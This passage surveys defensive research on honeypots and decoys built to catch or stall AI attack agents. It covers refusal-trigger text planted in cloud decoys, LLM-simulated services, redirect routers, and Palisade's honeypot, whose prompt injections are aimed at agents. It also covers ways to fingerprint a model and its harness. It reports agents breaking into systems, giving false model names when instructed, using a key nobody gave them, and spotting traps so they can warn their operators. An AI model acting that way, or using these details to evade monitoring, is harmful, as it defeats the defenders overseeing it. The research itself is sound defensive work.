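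The models were small, and the instructions named the pages to check, so the result of 19 out of 20 is weak evidence of how often an agent would find such a key by itself. The comparison does suggest that bait works best in a place the agent has to pass through, because an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore.

In July 2026, Tracebit tested stronger models in a more realistic setting. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with two American models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek 4 Pro. The researchers built an AWS account with about 300 resources to look like a company's, and left mistakes in it that opened ten routes of attack. Each agent got a key with few permissions and was told to do as much as it could without destroying anything, and to stay hidden where possible.

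Some runs took place in an account without decoys. In the others, the researchers added one decoy secret, which contained a short text written to trigger a model's safety refusals. For the American models this text mentioned dangerous biology. For the Chinese models it mentioned, in Chinese, topics that are politically sensitive in China. Reading the secret raised an alert and often stopped the agent:

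| Outcome | Runs without a decoy | Runs with the decoy and refusal text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |

Opus 4.8's rate of gaining administrator access fell from 93% to zero. The effect on Kimi was smaller. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reported alerts in all cases, but Tracebit makes the narrower claim in *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) that no run completed an attack route without triggering an alert. This must refer only to runs with the decoy, since the other account had nothing to trigger.

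The experiment compared the decoy plus its text against no decoy, so it can't isolate the effect of the text. An ordinary decoy secret would probably have stopped few agents, but Tracebit did not test that here. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result because it sells decoys and now offers the refusal texts as an option. Its *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* calls offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to the company's business.

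The refusal texts would help least against a rogue agent. Either the model or its provider can stop a run, and the political texts worked on Chinese models hosted by Chinese providers. An agent running open weights on stolen processors has no provider to interrupt it. It might also use a version with its safeguards removed, which Tracebit did not test. Against such an agent, the defender may have only the alert.

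A follow-up, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), tested the effect of adding nine kinds of deception, such as misleading reports and slow fake services, to ordinary decoys. Over 773 runs with seven models, adding all nine together cut the average number of completed objectives per run from 2.48 to 0.23. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, and Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive.

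### Who else sets off the alarm

Ordinary bots try keys left in public so quickly that a hit on one is almost no evidence of an AI agent. On August 29, 2026, one of hrbrmstr's decoys gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, the machine tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest language model. A machine in Brussels did the same on September 3, also after ten seconds. In six days, the decoys gave out 52 sets of credentials.

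The script behind the thefts also searched for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and MCP configuration files, so bait that seems specific to AI agents also draws conventional thieves. A thief's first command can show what they want. A separate group checked the keys' limits for sending email and text messages, which are useful to spammers. But the Tokyo script tried to get access to a language model, as a rogue agent might. The origin of a request is not conclusive either. According to *Honeypots for AI Agents*, Snare labels a visitor "Likely AI agent" when the request comes from cloud infrastructure, and this script ran on Google's cloud.

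Reactions were also fast in smaller trials. nelson.cloud's *Publishing Fake AWS API Keys on My Site* describes a decoy key in a public file that triggered an alert after about two minutes. Amazon's logging takes about that long, so a bot had probably tried the key almost immediately. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center saw attempts within minutes on keys posted to GitHub, the code-sharing platform, but only after days on keys in a website, though the sample was small.

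Legitimate security scans can set off a decoy key. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which found 1,748 working keys exposed on the web, notes that GitHub and similar platforms automatically scan for leaked secrets. To check whether a key works, a scanner usually has to send it to the service, which triggers the decoy's alarm. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure also respond to public leaks by disabling keys or notifying their owners. If a provider disabled a decoy this way, it would no longer work as a trap.

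A key on a private machine attracts fewer visitors, but most of them may not be AI agents either. Tracebit's *Detecting CI/CD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* describes attacks in 2026 in which criminals hid malware in software packages and build tools. The malware collected every key it could find, so it would have taken a decoy too.

Curious staff and routine software also trigger false alarms. Zeltser considers decoy web links in documentation the noisiest honeytokens, because people click them and build systems and indexing programs fetch them automatically. One of Snare's decoys contacts the alert server every time the machine's owner installs a Python package. A defender can avoid many of these alarms by choosing decoys that no routine program touches and placing them on machines that only agents use.

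Well-behaved agents are harder to exclude. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that an agent may read credential files while gathering context, or decide that a key it has found is relevant to its task. An alarm triggered by reading the files would go off in both cases, while one triggered by using a key would go off only if the agent tried the key. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the same bait and did not use it.

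Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that the defender can easily undo, such as blocking only that client for 15 minutes. Whether such a hit counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. A company that supervises its own agents should welcome the hit, because it shows that an agent used a key nobody gave it. Someone looking for rogue agents has to discard the hit, because the agent has an operator who can correct it.

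## Building decoy systems that an agent will keep exploring

Blocking a visitor on first contact with a decoy protects the target but ends the visit. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login service to a gateway that cut off whoever logged in. In one cloud test, the gateway refused the attacker's request for data within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. A defender who blocks this early knows only that something logged in to a decoy, not what it wanted or whether a person was directing it.

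### What a longer visit buys and costs

A longer visit can reveal what a visitor wants from a machine. An agent short of computing power might check the processors, download a model and set it to restart with the machine. The visit also shows which tools the visitor uses and how it responds when they fail. A simple script quits or retries the same command, while an agent can read the error message and try something else. If the visitor keeps adapting like this for hours with no sign of new instructions, it is probably working with little human help. But an agent launched by a human attacker can also run unattended for hours, so this doesn't show that nobody controls it.

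*SIPHON* (2017), a paper on decoys made from real devices, argues that high-interaction honeypots in general reveal more about an attacker's tools, tactics and motives because they don't restrict what the attacker does. But they are costly to maintain and produce so many records that analysis becomes difficult, and an intruder who gains full control can use the device for anything.

The actions that would best identify a rogue agent, such as renting a server or copying a model to another machine, need an outside connection. If the decoy's owner allows that connection, the decoy may help the agent spread. If the owner blocks it, the most useful evidence never appears, and the agent may abandon the decoy as useless. The owner could imitate outside services, but these would also have to look real.

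### Scripted replies, written replies and working systems

The simplest decoy is a fake login prompt with a few scripted replies. According to *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023), a low-interaction decoy is safe enough for a company's working network because visitors never reach the underlying operating system. But the script fails as soon as a visitor asks for something its author did not foresee.

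A language model can write a decoy system's replies. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a short example. Its program accepts a network connection and asks for a username and password. Once the visitor enters "admin" and "password123", the program sends each command to GPT-3.5 Turbo, together with the conversation so far. The model's instructions are to behave like the Linux computer of a junior engineer who is learning Python. With different instructions, the same program imitates a smart fridge. None of the visitor's commands run, so the visitor can't use them to take over a machine.

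Talos concedes that a skilled human would not be fooled for long. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) points to two weaknesses of such decoys: slow replies, which could alert an attacker, and inaccurate dates and times.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 16 web services to measure how long their replies would keep an AI agent engaged. They sent hacking agents to attack the services and gave each agent a specific goal, such as deleting a database table. The agents could give up or report that they had found a honeypot. They sent an average of 78.5 requests per visit to the language-model honeypots, compared with 30.7 to honeypots with scripted replies. In most cases, they identified the language-model honeypots well under 40% of the time. These honeypots also cost less to run than most of the attacking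 agents.

The number of requests is only a rough measure of what a defender learns. These services had nothing real to exploit, so a long visit could consist of many variations on one failed attack. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypot to convince the agent that the application was secure, visits became significantly longer, but the extra requests may have revealed little about the attacker. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, found it unclear whether the additional engagement justifies the cost of the model. It suggests that a fixed decoy filled with detailed, model-written files may be enough for scripted bots. Full simulation may be worthwhile only when a visitor does something the fixed decoy can't handle.

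A working copy of a real system avoids most of these inconsistencies because it runs the original software. It is also the most dangerous option, since a successful intruder can run code on it. Spending more can reduce the danger. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy that combines real industrial controllers with a simulated plant, and rates its risk as low and its cost as high.

| Decoy | Realism | Price | Risk to the owner |
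|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login prompt | Fails when a visitor goes beyond the script | Very low | Low, because there is little behind it |
| Service with model-written replies | Can answer most commands, but may be slow or contradict itself | A model call for each new reply | Low, because commands do not run on a real machine |
| Working copy of a real system | Close to the original | A second system to run and maintain | High unless the owner isolates it |

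### Decoys beside a real target

Several teams have tested whether decoys can keep an attack agent busy while the real target remains open. The easiest approach is to plant misleading text. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques, including a note claiming that all known vulnerabilities have been fixed and a set of files that refer to each other in a circle.

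Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the defence on 11 practice machines against PentestGPT, a harness for break-in tests, using GPT-4o. They planted ten misleading items on each machine and ran the agent three times with the defence and three times without it. With the defence, the agent never got into a machine, which the researchers report as a 100% success rate. But even without the defence, it failed to get into four of the machines.

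Newer models are harder to distract this way. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 items based on the same techniques and a related defence. Four models attacked 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real vulnerabilities with an automatic grader. Given three attempts at each application, the models succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, both with and without the planted items. Eight items had no visible effect on what the agents did, and the other five added only one or two actions.

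AgentSnare replaces the fixed text with a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. A program in front of the real application adds hints to the application's web pages, pointing to a maintenance login that needs no password. The login leads to an imitation operating system. When the agent opens something that does not exist yet, such as a configuration file, a small language model writes it to fit what the agent has already seen. Conventional software then checks that the file is consistent with the rest of the decoy and contains no real secrets. It stores the file, so the agent will find it again later with any changes the agent has made.

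The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model wrote three possible pieces of decoy content, and a simulated attacker produced four reactions to each. The small model learned from the content that most often kept the attacker exploring.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the decoy held an agent in two ways:

share absorbed = tool calls to the decoy / all tool calls

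retention = tool calls to the decoy after first entry / all tool calls after first entry

AgentSnare received 49.9% of all calls and had a retention of 57.2%. It also misled the agents about their success, since 648 of their 724 valid claims of completing the task rested on evidence from the decoy. None of the 60 combinations ended with a break-in to the real application, compared with 19 for the older Cowrie decoy and 13 for HoneyLLMd, another decoy that uses a language model. All three decoys used the same hints, so the difference came from what the agents found after logging in.

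Further tests suggest that consistency mattered a lot. Against a different attacking model, a decoy in which GPT-6 Luna wrote each reply unaided left 4 of the 15 applications open to attack. Giving Luna AgentSnare's stored files and checks reduced this to one, and the full system reduced it to zero. The small model also kept the decoy fast: a typical reply took about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 visitors at once. Using one of the most capable commercial models instead would cost between $0.72 and $3.61 per visit.

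The real application remained reachable throughout. Each agent had a limit of 200 tool calls, so every call it made in the decoy left one fewer for the real target. An attacker with a higher limit might still get through.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) gives a web application a fake address that ordinary users have no reason to visit. A language model writes the replies from that address, based on the real application's state. If an agent keeps probing, the replies show stronger signs of a weakness and eventually include a request for an API key, to try to get the agent to hand over its own.

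The researchers tested eight agent harnesses with two models each, running every combination three times. AgentTrap reduced successful attacks on the real application from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%). Two harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight prevented attacks. The decoy obtained an API key in nine runs. Such a key could help a provider find the agent's account, but an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model may not have one. As *Say Shibboleth* notes, neither AgentSnare nor AgentTrap identifies which model or harness a visitor is using.

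### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to remove the agent's choice between the decoy and the real target. Once the system identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all further requests to an isolated copy of the application.

Before any attack, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code and configuration and sends requests to a test copy. It lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, without knowing which vulnerability the researchers will use to test the defence. A second agent uses this list to design decoy pages, fake services, honeytokens and hints that lead to them. Automatic checks reject any decoy page whose address already exists in the real application. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application.

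A router, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, then handles each visitor's requests and treats every visitor as normal at first. It marks a visitor as suspect if they send a burst of requests for missing pages or text typical of an attack, such as database commands hidden in a search term. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy, use a honeytoken or send attack text to one of the predicted places. The router sends the confirming request and all of that visitor's later requests to the copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

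The researchers tested this against attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 and by ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

| Attacker and tasks | Real targets compromised without decoys | Real targets compromised with planned decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
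| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The Opus result is the least independent, because the researchers designed the decoys using observations of this model on these tasks. The ARTEX runs on the new tasks are a better test, since neither the attacker nor the tasks influenced the design.

In the first ARTEX experiment, nine of the 40 tasks had no valid run with the planned decoys, seven because the run used a prohibited web tool and two because set-up failed. This left 15 of the 20 targets that ARTEX had compromised without decoys, and the new tasks added another 15 such targets. ARTEX compromised none of these 30 targets when the decoys were in place, but the 95% confidence interval still includes a true compromise rate of up to 11.6%.

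ARTEX often still broke in, but into the copy instead of the real system. It did so in 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically confirmed ARTEX within half a minute, after a median of six requests on CVE-Bench and five on the new tasks. The copy therefore received most of each attack, and the owner could watch a successful break-in without losing the real system.

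This worked partly because ARTEX tried many things before it found the flaw. The planning agent had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of its 39 CVE-Bench plans. In the other 17, the router depended on ARTEX touching a decoy or attacking another predicted place first. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a page that did not exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that went straight to a flaw the plan had missed could compromise the real application before the router reacted.

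Roh and colleagues also tested an expanded version in which a language model added decoys during the attack and the router had more ways to confirm an attacker. Opus compromised one target instead of five, and ARTEX again compromised none. The two versions' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so most of the benefit seems to come from the cheaper plan made in advance.

Each result comes from a single run per task, and agents behave differently from run to run. The drop in compromises is too large to be due to chance, but the experiments can't show how often a given application would withstand repeated attacks.

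The tests also made it unusually easy to follow the attacker. The attacker had its own entrance to the application, called a listener, so the router could attribute every request there to the same client. On a public website, the router would have to identify visitors by their network address or login session, and it would treat an attacker that changed these as a new, normal visitor. OpenAI's agents had several relays when they attacked Hugging Face, so an agent might well change its address.

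To check for false alarms, the researchers ran a harmless crawler, a program that follows links through a site. The router treated it as normal in 115 of 117 runs and marked it as suspect in the other two, both on an application with many broken links. It never confirmed the crawler as an attacker. This is encouraging, though the crawler did not log in, search or upload files as real users do. The crawler also used a separate listener, so the router never had to tell its traffic from an attacker's. A mistake would be serious for a real user, because the router never sends anyone back from the copy.

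The crawler test does not measure the false-alarm rate for detecting AI agents. The router detects attacks, so it would also send a person or a conventional scanner to the copy if they used the same database commands.

### Protecting a target or detecting an agent

Roh and colleagues did not test a router that simply blocked confirmed attackers. Such a router might protect the application just as well, since Ghifiardi found that closing a leak prevented as many thefts as putting a decoy in its place. The copy's clearest advantage over blocking is that it lets the defender see what the attacker does next.

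That record matters most to someone looking for rogue agents, but these studies mainly measured whether the real target survived. They also began with an agent that already had the target's address and a reason to attack it. In AgentSnare, the hints to the decoy were in the very pages that the agent was examining. A rogue agent would first have to find a decoy among all the machines on the internet and then choose it over the others. The chance of getting a useful record is roughly

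P(finds the decoy) × P(enters it, having found it) × P(stays long enough, having entered).

The studies provide some evidence about the last factor and almost none about the first. Their figures for how often agents enter a decoy probably don't apply to the open internet, where no researcher has told the agent which site to attack.

An agent's goal also affects how long it stays. The agents in these experiments were trying to get a secret or proof of a successful break-in, and convincing text was often enough. A rogue agent might seek working processors, which written replies can't supply. Those replies may still reveal what the agent is looking for, but observing how it uses computing power would require a real machine and much stricter isolation.

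The results apply most directly to decoys inside an AI laboratory or a company's private network. An agent working there may come across a decoy while exploring, as OpenAI's agents could have done when they scanned the company's research network in June. The defender also owns the surrounding systems, so it can place hints along an agent's likely routes and read the source code of the applications the defender wants to copy.

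## Telling an AI agent from a script and from a person

The router that Roh and colleagues built detects only attacks, so a defender looking for AI agents also has to tell them apart from other visitors. On the open internet, most visitors are scripts, which repeat a fixed series of steps, and a few are people typing commands. An agent can resemble either, because it sends commands at machine speed like a script but adapts to the replies like a person.

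### Palisade's two-step test

In October 2024, Palisade Research published a test for this problem, which it revised in January 2025. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, the imitation SSH server, to show visitors text addressed to a language model. They put the text in the banner shown on a new connection, in the output of common commands and in some files. In one message, they asked the model to send the command "cat8193" before doing anything else. In another, they told it that the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. They then asked any visitor that sent the right answer for a poem about its original purpose and goals on the server, hoping that an agent would reveal its operator's instructions.

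In earlier tests of several kinds of injection on agents running GPT-4o, an "important message" that gave the agent an extra task worked better than the older method of telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Asking for the agent's own instructions worked less often, so the researchers saved that request for visitors that had already complied once.

The other half of the test is response time. In the same trials, the agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read a message and type an answer.

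| Visitor | Response to the planted instruction | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Ignores it | Usually under 1.7 seconds |
| AI agent | Follows it, if the injection works | Usually under 1.7 seconds |
| Person | Can follow it, but has little reason to | Several seconds or more |

Only the planted instruction separates an agent from a script. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* assumes that conventional bots can't trigger it. Timing can't separate the two, because Reworr and Volkov found that most of the bots attacking their honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Checking for a quick reply therefore removes only the false alarms caused by people. The test classifies an agent that ignores the instruction as a script, however cleverly the agent behaves afterwards.

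Palisade classified visitors that followed the instruction as "potential" agents, and those that also responded quickly as "confirmed" agents. Of more than eight million recorded attempts, eight came from potential agents. In one session, the visitor followed the instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its own instructions. In another, the visitor also complied but often waited more than 10 seconds between commands. *Hunting for AI hackers*, Palisade's shorter account, concludes that this second visitor was probably a person who happened to comply, though it might have been a slow agent.

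The 1.7-second figure may already be out of date, because it comes from GPT-4o agents giving short answers and many newer models reason at length before they act. In a log in *Say Shibboleth*, an agent running Kimi-K3 took almost nine seconds to submit a paragraph of about 60 words. Palisade's threshold would class it as a person, although nobody types that fast. Comparing the time with the amount of new text would work better, but a person pasting from a chatbot could still look like an agent. A single cut-off also can't capture the irregular pauses that the security company LimaCharlie describes in agents, which it says are faster than people and slower than scripts but stop to evaluate what they have found.

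### Why prompt injection is weakening as a test

In late 2024, planted instructions seemed to work on almost any agent. Pasquini and colleagues claimed that Mantis, their system for sabotaging attacking agents, was over 95% effective against automated attacks by language models, according to The Stack's *Mantis framework poisons, traps hackers' AI agents in a tarpit*. Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions, because criminals also use them to hijack ordinary assistants.

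Models have not all improved equally at resisting injected commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs that eight models were reading to diagnose faults. When the models were free to act on what they read, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Even when told not to carry out any fixes, Llama ran it in 30% of trials. An injection test would therefore catch agents built on some models and miss agents built on others. If attackers switched to more resistant models, the number of detected agents could fall while the real number rose.

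An appendix to *Say Shibboleth* compares prompt injection with a required field as ways to get an attacking agent to name its model. Both were tested on a decoy MCP server, which gives agents access to tools. The server held credentials for deploying software to electricity substations. In one version, it opened a session only after the visitor stated which model it was running. In two others, a planted "important message" asked the agent to report its model to a separate address. Five models attacked each version three times. The required field obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection obtained it in none of 30.

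The agents responded to the injection by posting to the address 27 times, but their messages were empty or contained "test-model" or "Mixtral", a name one version of the injection had used to address them. A script is unlikely to send "Mixtral", so an injection that fails to identify which model is running may still show that a model is present.

The planted message also warns the agent. Every agent recognised it as a prompt injection while still attacking. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had found the name of their machine, which contained the word "trap". In 12 of the 21 remaining injection runs, the message led the agent to call the server a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, who could then keep other agents away. No agent treated the required field as hostile during the attack, although two of nine mentioned it when the researchers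 interviewed them afterwards.

*Say Shibboleth* used a published injection word for word, and a new one might do better. But its researchers now consider prompt injections in honeypots unreliable against the strongest models. Their judgement carries some weight because the team includes Reworr and Pasquini, who were among the first to use the method.

Other designers have also looked for alternatives to injection. Most of the 15 techniques that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues proposed work without it. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a commercial decoy called Agent Provocateur, which exploits how easily agents follow suggestions in whatever they read.

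### Withholding what the agent wants

*Say Shibboleth* takes its name from a biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word. Its decoys offer a reward, such as the substation credentials, but withhold it until the visitor supplies something revealing. The agent complies to get the reward, and the decoy never has to address the model or interfere with its task.

The paper calls each point where a visitor has to supply something a gate. Even an ordinary login is a gate, since the visitor chooses a username and password, but many agents may choose the same ones. The researchers measure how well a gate separates agents by comparing how often each agent gives each answer. For two agents with answer probabilities P and Q, the total variation distance is

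TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible answers x.

The distance is 0 if both agents answer the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. A gate's score, written δ, is the average distance over all pairs of different agents.

Suppose a form asks for the title of a planned change. Model A writes "Deploy" 80% of the time and "Rollout" 20%, while model B writes "Deploy" 30% of the time and "Rollout" 70%. The distance between them is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If both models are equally likely to visit, a defender who sees one answer can guess the model correctly 75% of the time at best, compared with 50% by chance. If a third model, C, answers exactly as A does, the three pairwise distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their average, δ, falls to 0.33. Someone who looks only at δ could miss that the gate never separates A from C.

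Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the researchers estimated the separation by experiment. They had Claude Opus 5 design a decoy, then sent agents to attack the decoy. Another model tried to sort the records by which agent had produced them. The researchers also asked each attacking agent after its run whether it had suspected a trap. A separate model used the results to revise the design.

### Asking for a name

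The MCP decoy requests the name of the visitor's model during the opening exchange. Its designers tied the question to a real but optional protocol feature that lets a server run a language model through the visitor's software, so the question looks routine. The server never shows an example of a valid answer, because agents copy examples. It also rejects placeholders and the names of retired models.

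Agents declared a name more than once in 80% of runs, and in 31% they gave at least two different names. In 32% of runs they gave at least one false name, most often that of a retired model or a placeholder. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six retired models before giving its own on the seventh attempt. An agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 69 different strings and gave its real name once.

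The researchers found that they could solve most of this problem with a simple rule, which is to accept the first name that has the right format, belongs to a language model and is not on a list of common false answers. This rule identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they accepted an agent's first answer without checking it.

A declared name can also reveal a model that the defender has never tested. In a small trial on the internet, one visitor identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been part of the experiments. However, a defender there normally has no independent way to check such an answer.

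### Matching the writing to stored samples

If an agent gives no valid name, the researchers examine how it writes. To get the credentials from the MCP decoy, the agent has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each text must be at least 80 characters, and the server rejects exact repeats.

The software breaks the texts into sequences of two to five characters and gives less weight to sequences that most texts share. It then averages the results over everything the agent wrote to get the agent's fingerprint. The defender already has a template for each known model, made by averaging its fingerprints from several practice attacks. After subtracting what all the models have in common, the software picks the template most similar to the new fingerprint. To add a new model, the defender only has to record a few practice attacks.

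The researchers tested 15 models in several harnesses, with seven goals, such as collecting credentials or leaving a way back in. They ran six attacks for each pairing of model and harness. Besides the MCP server, they used an imitation help desk that communicates through A2A, a protocol for exchanging messages between agents. In some tests, they left one harness or one goal out of the stored samples to see how well the method handled an unfamiliar attacker.

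| Evidence | MCP server: correct model | A2A help desk: correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name alone | 88% | 90% |
| Writing style alone | 36–45% | 51–54% |
| Declared name, or style if there is none | 90–91% | 92% |

Writing style identifies models better than random guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, but it adds only two or three percentage points to the combined result. The headline figure of about 90% therefore mostly reflects how often agents put their real name in a form when nobody has told them not to. Style also works much better for some models than for others. On its own, it identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

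### Signs of the harness

The harness affects what a model writes much less than it affects how the model's commands run. *Say Shibboleth* therefore uses a separate decoy to identify it, an imitation controller for installing software on a group of machines. The controller's log contains three credentials, and any one of them gives access to the reward. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and tokens before the model sees them, and each does so by its own rules:

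| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown whole | Shortened | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Token in two parts | Shortened | Shown whole | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Token in three parts | Shortened | Shortened | Shown whole | Shown whole |

The decoy's owner sees only the credential that comes back. A complete three-part token rules out Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which would have shortened it. A shortened credential reveals more, because harnesses mark the missing part in different ways. It may also show a defender who does not yet know what is visiting that the visitor is an agent, since a script that copied the password straight from the log would send all of it, and a person reading the log would see all of it.

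Delays provide further evidence. When the agent asks the controller to retry a failed installation, the server holds the request open for 150 seconds. A harness might end the command after a fixed time, or leave it running while the model continues. The server records which side closed the connection and whether other requests arrived in the meantime. The agent also has to check each failed machine, and the server takes a second or two to answer each check. Overlapping checks suggest that the harness runs several commands at once.

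The researchers read the source code of about 20 harnesses to find their default settings, and wrote rules from those settings before running the attacks. The rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs across the four harnesses in the table. About half of the correct answers relied on weaker evidence that a model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that harness from those of the model.

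### Agents told to lie

An attacker who knows about these decoys can tell the agent to hide its identity. *Say Shibboleth* tested this instruction on six models, adding a false name for the agents to use, and they gave that name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and so did the accuracy of the combined method, which trusts any valid name. Writing style still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction.

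This suggests the instruction changed what the agents called themselves but not much about how they wrote. But the test conditions favoured a high figure like 77%, because the researchers used one goal and their stored samples already covered every model, harness and goal in the test. In the wider experiments on the same decoy, going by style alone gave the right answer only about half the time.

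The paper proposes accepting a declared name only if the defender has a writing template for that model. This raised accuracy against the lying agents from 8% to 79%, largely because the false names all belonged to models without a template. An attacker could get around the rule by declaring a common model, for which the defender probably has a template. The rule would also discard the name of any model too new to have a template, as with the DeepSeek-V4.1 visitor. A defender might do better to keep both the declared name and the writing-style result, and treat a mismatch between them as a warning sign.

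A more thorough disguise might also affect the style. *AgentTrace* (2026) replaces an agent's identity in its basic instructions and argues that this defeats conventional methods of attributing text to a model. It instead has the agent copy ambiguous strings into a tool's input and studies how the agent repairs the resulting errors. A honeypot's owner can't use this test directly, because it requires control over the agent's instructions, but could build a service whose errors force similar repairs.

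### Shell commands and other habits

Trace, a system that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026, identifies a model's family from the shell commands that an agent runs on a honeypot, so it doesn't need a form. According to *Say Shibboleth*, it named the correct family in 98% of sessions. The experiment covered seven models, each from a different family, and all of them attacked the same practice scenario. The test sessions also came from the same set-up as the training sessions. A different model from the same family, or the same model with a different goal, might behave less predictably.

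Trace's figure also comes from a closed-set test, in which every visitor belongs to one of the known groups. On the internet, such a classifier would have to give even a person or a script one of its seven labels. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies models from how they browse websites, describes a harder, open-set test, in which the researchers leave one agent out of the training data and check whether the software labels it "unknown". But their method also assumes that the website's owner has already ruled out a human visitor.

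Evidence that could separate agents from other visitors has come mostly from small observations. Candela, in *Catching AI red teamers in the wild*, reports what happened on a decoy website built with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework. Within hours, it received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Candela identified four signs of an AI agent:

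- The visitor switched between curl (a command-line download tool), Python and what appeared to be a web browser.
- It found fake credentials in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't normally display.
- Its requests came in bursts with a sawtooth rhythm.
- It changed its strategy partway through.

Together these signs are suggestive, but nobody confirmed what the visitor was. Fifty-eight requests in 19 minutes is about three a minute, which a person with ordinary tools could manage. Many people share each Tor exit, so some of the apparent switching could have come from separate visitors. Finding credentials in a comment shows little by itself, because credential-stealing scripts search page code too. The find would be stronger evidence if the comment described the password in a sentence and the visitor had to work out what to type.

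A change of strategy helps rule out a simple script but is less useful for recognising an attacker. Sophos' *Agents vs telemetry* describes a legitimate agent that tried to download Python from its official website. After security software blocked several of the agent's attempts with one Windows tool, it switched to another. Intruders often use both tools, and Sophos notes that harmless agents now routinely change methods like this. A defender who sees this behaviour on a private network may have found an AI agent that is only trying to finish its job.

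Agents are easier to tell from people when both use a web browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human volunteers who booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a specially built website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The technical details of the browser helped less, because several agents shared them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds evidence from the network connection, including how the visitor's software sets up encryption. It tested three open-source agents on the same model, so the measured differences among them came from their software. These methods would suit a decoy bank or a decoy data centre with a sign-up page, but an agent that connects to a server by SSH produces no mouse movements to observe.

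### Unfamiliar models and people with assistants

The high accuracy figures come from laboratory attacks by agents that the researchers chose and launched themselves. They had to do this because scoring a detection method requires knowing what each attacker is. On the internet, researchers can rarely find that out. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 confirmed that one real attacker was using DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

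*Say Shibboleth* also assumes that the visitor is an AI agent, so it gives no false-alarm rate for people or scripts. Its gates might still replace the prompt injection in Palisade's test. A script without a language model can't write a sensible risk assessment for a service it has never seen, and a person can't write one in nine seconds. A defender could therefore demand a piece of writing and compare its length with the time the visitor took to produce it. Someone would have to run this on ordinary internet traffic to find out how often it fails.

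Unknown models are a particular problem for the writing test, which has no "unknown" label of the kind that *Known By Their Actions* requires. Its software always picks the closest template, even if the text resembles none of them, though it can accept a new template without retraining. An attacker might also train an open-weight model further, for instance to remove its refusals. *Say Shibboleth* tested models as their developers released them, so it doesn't show whether a modified version would still match the original's template. A rogue agent might well run on a modified model, because one without safeguards would be more likely to break into other machines.

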